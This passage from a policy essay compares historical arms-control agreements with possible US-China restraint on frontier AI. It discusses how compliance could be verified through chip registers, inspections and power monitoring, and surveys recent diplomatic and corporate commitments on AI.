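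The Cold War also doesn't show that a country has to lead to be safe, since each side needed only enough surviving weapons to retaliate after an attack. Both sides took years to develop these forces and the habits that went with them. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis.

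## When rivals have restrained themselves, and what it took

Ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They still distrusted each other and kept building warheads. Rivals have limited their weapons several times in the past century without becoming friends, so premise 2 of the race argument, that a rival will not slow down, isn't always true.

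Agreements between rivals to restrain themselves have tended to last under four conditions. Both sides feared something that an unrestrained contest would bring. Each could detect cheating in time to respond. A cheater couldn't gain much before the other side responded. And someone found a first step that was safe to take with a rival they didn't trust.

How quickly a country has to notice cheating depends on how much it can afford to lose. Suppose America and China agree to develop frontier AI at half the present pace, and one of them secretly continues at full pace. If the other takes d months to notice and r months to respond, the cheat gains

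(1 − 0.5) × (d + r) months.

If cheating goes unnoticed for six months (d) and the response takes two (r), the cheater gains four months. China is about seven months behind, so if it cheated, it would still be three months behind. With the same response time, America would lose its lead only if the cheating went unnoticed for more than a year. China would be in a weaker position, because a four-month gain for America would leave it 11 months behind. An intelligence explosion would leave much less time to detect cheating and respond.

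### Battleships and biological weapons

On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of such ships in the ratio 5:5:3 for America, Britain and Japan, with less for France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years.

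All five governments wanted to save money. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because America and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew how much Japan would concede.

The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each navy could count its rivals' battleships because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. Tonnage was harder to check, and Japan and Italy built cruisers well above the limit of 10,000 tons while reporting false figures. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building them until America, Britain and Japan agreed to limits in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later.

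Rivals thus stopped an expensive race for about 14 years by limiting something they could count. The limits didn't satisfy Japan, which wanted to expand. Critics say the treaty weakened America before Pearl Harbor, but for most of those years Congress didn't pay for all the ships the treaty allowed.

President Nixon asked for nothing in return when he renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable in battle, and America could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it included no inspections.

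The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement.

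Opponents of unilateral restraint can fairly cite this case. Nixon's example didn't persuade Moscow, and a treaty without inspections didn't stop a government that saw military value in cheating. His decision still looks right, because America gave up something it didn't need. The same would be true of an AI testing law that delays developers by a few days, but it would be true of a long halt to frontier training only if a lead in AI turns out to matter much less than Aschenbrenner expects.

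### Nuclear tests and missiles

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and invited the West to do the same. Britain and America finished their own series before stopping. From early November 1958 all three refrained from testing while they negotiated, though no treaty bound them. In December 1959 President Eisenhower declared that America was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

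At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, so it must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks but took nearly eight months to begin a new series in the atmosphere.

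Everyone noticed the Soviet tests at once, but the United States wasn't ready to respond in full. An AI pause could have the same weakness. In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, the stock of chips doubles every six months even if a lab pauses, and after a year's pause the lab can restart its research at about twice the speed. If an agreement stopped training but let both countries keep building data centers, the first country to break it could advance very quickly.

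The next attempt went better. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that America would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained too. Within two months America, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People in America and the Soviet Union feared radioactive fallout, and each government could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory. Small underground tests were easier to confuse with earthquakes. To verify a ban on them, Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year, but Moscow offered three, so the treaty left underground testing legal. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

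The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 relied on much closer inspection. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and admitted each other's inspectors for 13 years, including permanent teams at the gates of a missile plant in each country. Banning the whole class made the inspectors' job easier, because a single missile would prove a violation.

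Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The treaty is good evidence that enemies can accept intrusive inspection. It also supports the view that threats push rivals to negotiate, because NATO had begun deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, four years before the Soviet Union agreed to give up its missiles.

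| Agreement | Shared fear | How cheating came to light | Gain from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Ruinous spending | Ships were visible, their true weight was not | Heavier cruisers | Lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weak on the Soviet side | An accident, then a defector | A secret arsenal | Still in force, after a huge violation |
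| Test moratorium, 1958 | Fallout | At once | A head start in new tests | Ended in 1961 |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout | At once | Small, since underground tests were legal | Still in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Nuclear war in Europe | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Missiles the other side lacked | Ended in 2019 |

### Checking an agreement on AI

Frontier training is easier to monitor than most research, because it needs a very large number of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. A government could start by requiring manufacturers to register each chip and owners to report every sale. It could also check where a chip is by sending it a message that only that chip can answer. If the answer arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

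A register would miss chips bought before it began and any that China made in secret. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could also use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. Even an accurate register shows only where the chips are, so someone would still have to find out what they are being used for.

Inspectors at a data center could compare the chips with the register and see how they are connected. A large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, whereas chips serving customers can work in small, separate groups. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips had been used for. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors could repeat a few short stretches of the run to test whether the record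 was genuine. The method would not find undeclared data centers.

Electricity use could help find one. The table shows how long a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take. It assumes the run uses Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, with each chip drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The last column also assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year for two years.

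| Chips | Power | Time today | Time after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9½ months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 10½ months |

A site that uses 140 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators, but one that uses 14 could pass for a large factory. Each year, better algorithms let smaller sites do the same work, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any compute limit and inspectors would have to watch more and more sites. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban on using AI to automate AI research, because a data center whose AI agents are doing research looks much like one serving customers.

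Whistleblowers can report things that satellites can't see, such as a secret project or a new training method. An agreement could require each government to protect them. But the Soviet biological program employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret AI project would risk an espionage charge.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If chip records, inspections, power monitoring and whistleblowers each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation within six months, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 percent. That assumes the checks fail independently, but a well-hidden site full of unregistered chips could defeat several at once.

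### Why weapons are harder to inspect

Most of these checks depend on size, but developers can train a drone's software on a modest number of chips. The only difference between a drone that waits for a pilot's approval and one that doesn't may also be a setting its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

Armies have a better reason than AI companies to keep inspectors out, because someone who learns how a drone recognizes tanks can learn how to disguise them. Outsiders would also notice little when an army uses a general-purpose model to plan attacks, since the work runs in an ordinary data center.

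Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep a record of each attack, including the operator's decision, and give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. If someone later alleged a violation, the army could show the record, and the body could use the fingerprint to check whether it had been altered. This would keep the record secret until then, but it couldn't prove that the army had recorded every attack. Limits on things that inspectors can count, such as long-range drones, would be easier to check, but they would also restrict drones with human pilots.

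### Talks on military AI

Governments hold UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. They had long disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons, but an expert group reached consensus on a definition in September 2026, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

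They made much less progress towards a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding one by 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

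The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" that rule. Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty against landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared Russia. If the main military powers refused to sign a ban on autonomous weapons, it could still stigmatize them, but it would do little to reassure a country that expected to face them.

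A separate series of summits on military AI produces only voluntary declarations, and America and China have lost interest even in those. Both endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, Reuters reported, and America and China declined. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

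### Washington and Beijing

America and China have made more progress with each other. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was an early step, and after Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said the talks would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American government announced them as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government as an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

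Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has said that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and terrorists or criminals who gain cyber or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are good first subjects because both governments would suffer and neither gains much by keeping the other ignorant. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides scheduled the next round for 27 November.

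Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let it act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of an offensive.

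No written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said the technology should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. So far, the promise is weaker than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which was public and covered one clearly defined decision.

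None of this restricts the race for frontier AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and the US tightened its chip restrictions the same week. But the US and Chinese militaries are talking more often. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss avoiding dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that they are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Hotlines and accident rules make it less likely that a malfunction will start a war, but they don't slow an arms race.

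### Promises between companies

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories, that the companies then coordinate the pace of development, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

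One company's restraint therefore led a rival to make the same promise, but the promise barely slows either of them, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would match a six-month delay. Coordinating the pace would also be legally risky, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce. The companies would probably need the government's permission or, better, a law that bound all of them.

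The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised what Gan describes as four layers of safety controls and audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that these include an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, but it could prepare for an agreement that does by giving auditors experience inside the laboratories. But Beijing is unlikely to trust auditors who answer only to American companies, so a treaty would need inspectors whom both countries trusted.

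### Three ways to begin

A country can restrain itself unilaterally, offer to stop if its rival stops, or take small steps and continue only if the rival responds.

Unilateral restraint is the simplest kind because it needs no negotiation. Hundreds of scientists and public figures came close to asking for it in the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's reply that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The Soviet response to Nixon supports that worry, and the United States could lose its lead within about a year if it halted completely. The objection is much weaker against rules that delay developers by a few days, or against giving up a weapon that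 a country would be better off without whatever its rivals do.

A conditional offer avoids this danger, because the country that makes it keeps going if the other refuses. Kennedy's promise in 1963 was conditional, and so is Fitzpatrick's demand for global guardrails. Skeptics object that governments can use a condition as an excuse to keep racing, each insisting that the other prove its good faith first while their diplomats argue about inspections. Underground testing continued for decades after 1963 partly for this reason.

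Timing is also a problem. In 1958 Moscow proposed a halt just after finishing its own tests, and to Beijing, an American proposal to freeze AI while America is seven months ahead would look similar. China would probably want something in return for a freeze, as Japan did for accepting a smaller fleet in 1922. Access to chips is the obvious offer, but it would shrink the lead that the freeze was supposed to protect.

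The psychologist Charles Osgood set out a step-by-step approach to restraint in 1962. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites the other side to respond however it likes. It keeps enough strength to defend itself and makes larger concessions only if the other side responds. The most impressive example came in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September that America would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and the two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty.

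Skeptics reply that Gorbachev was leading a collapsing country that badly wanted better relations, which doesn't describe Xi. Nobody verified the withdrawals, and American officials later said Russia hadn't kept all its promises. A cautious exchange of concessions could also take years, which may be too slow for AI. And a government that makes only minor concessions learns little about whether its rival would make a major one.

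But the approach limits what a country can lose. America and China could first exchange incident reports and test results, then publish how many advanced chips each has. Next, America could halve the pace of its frontier training for two months and offer to continue if China did the same and let inspectors confirm it. If China refused, America would have lost about one month of a seven-month lead. The same experiment would be much riskier after an intelligence explosion had begun.
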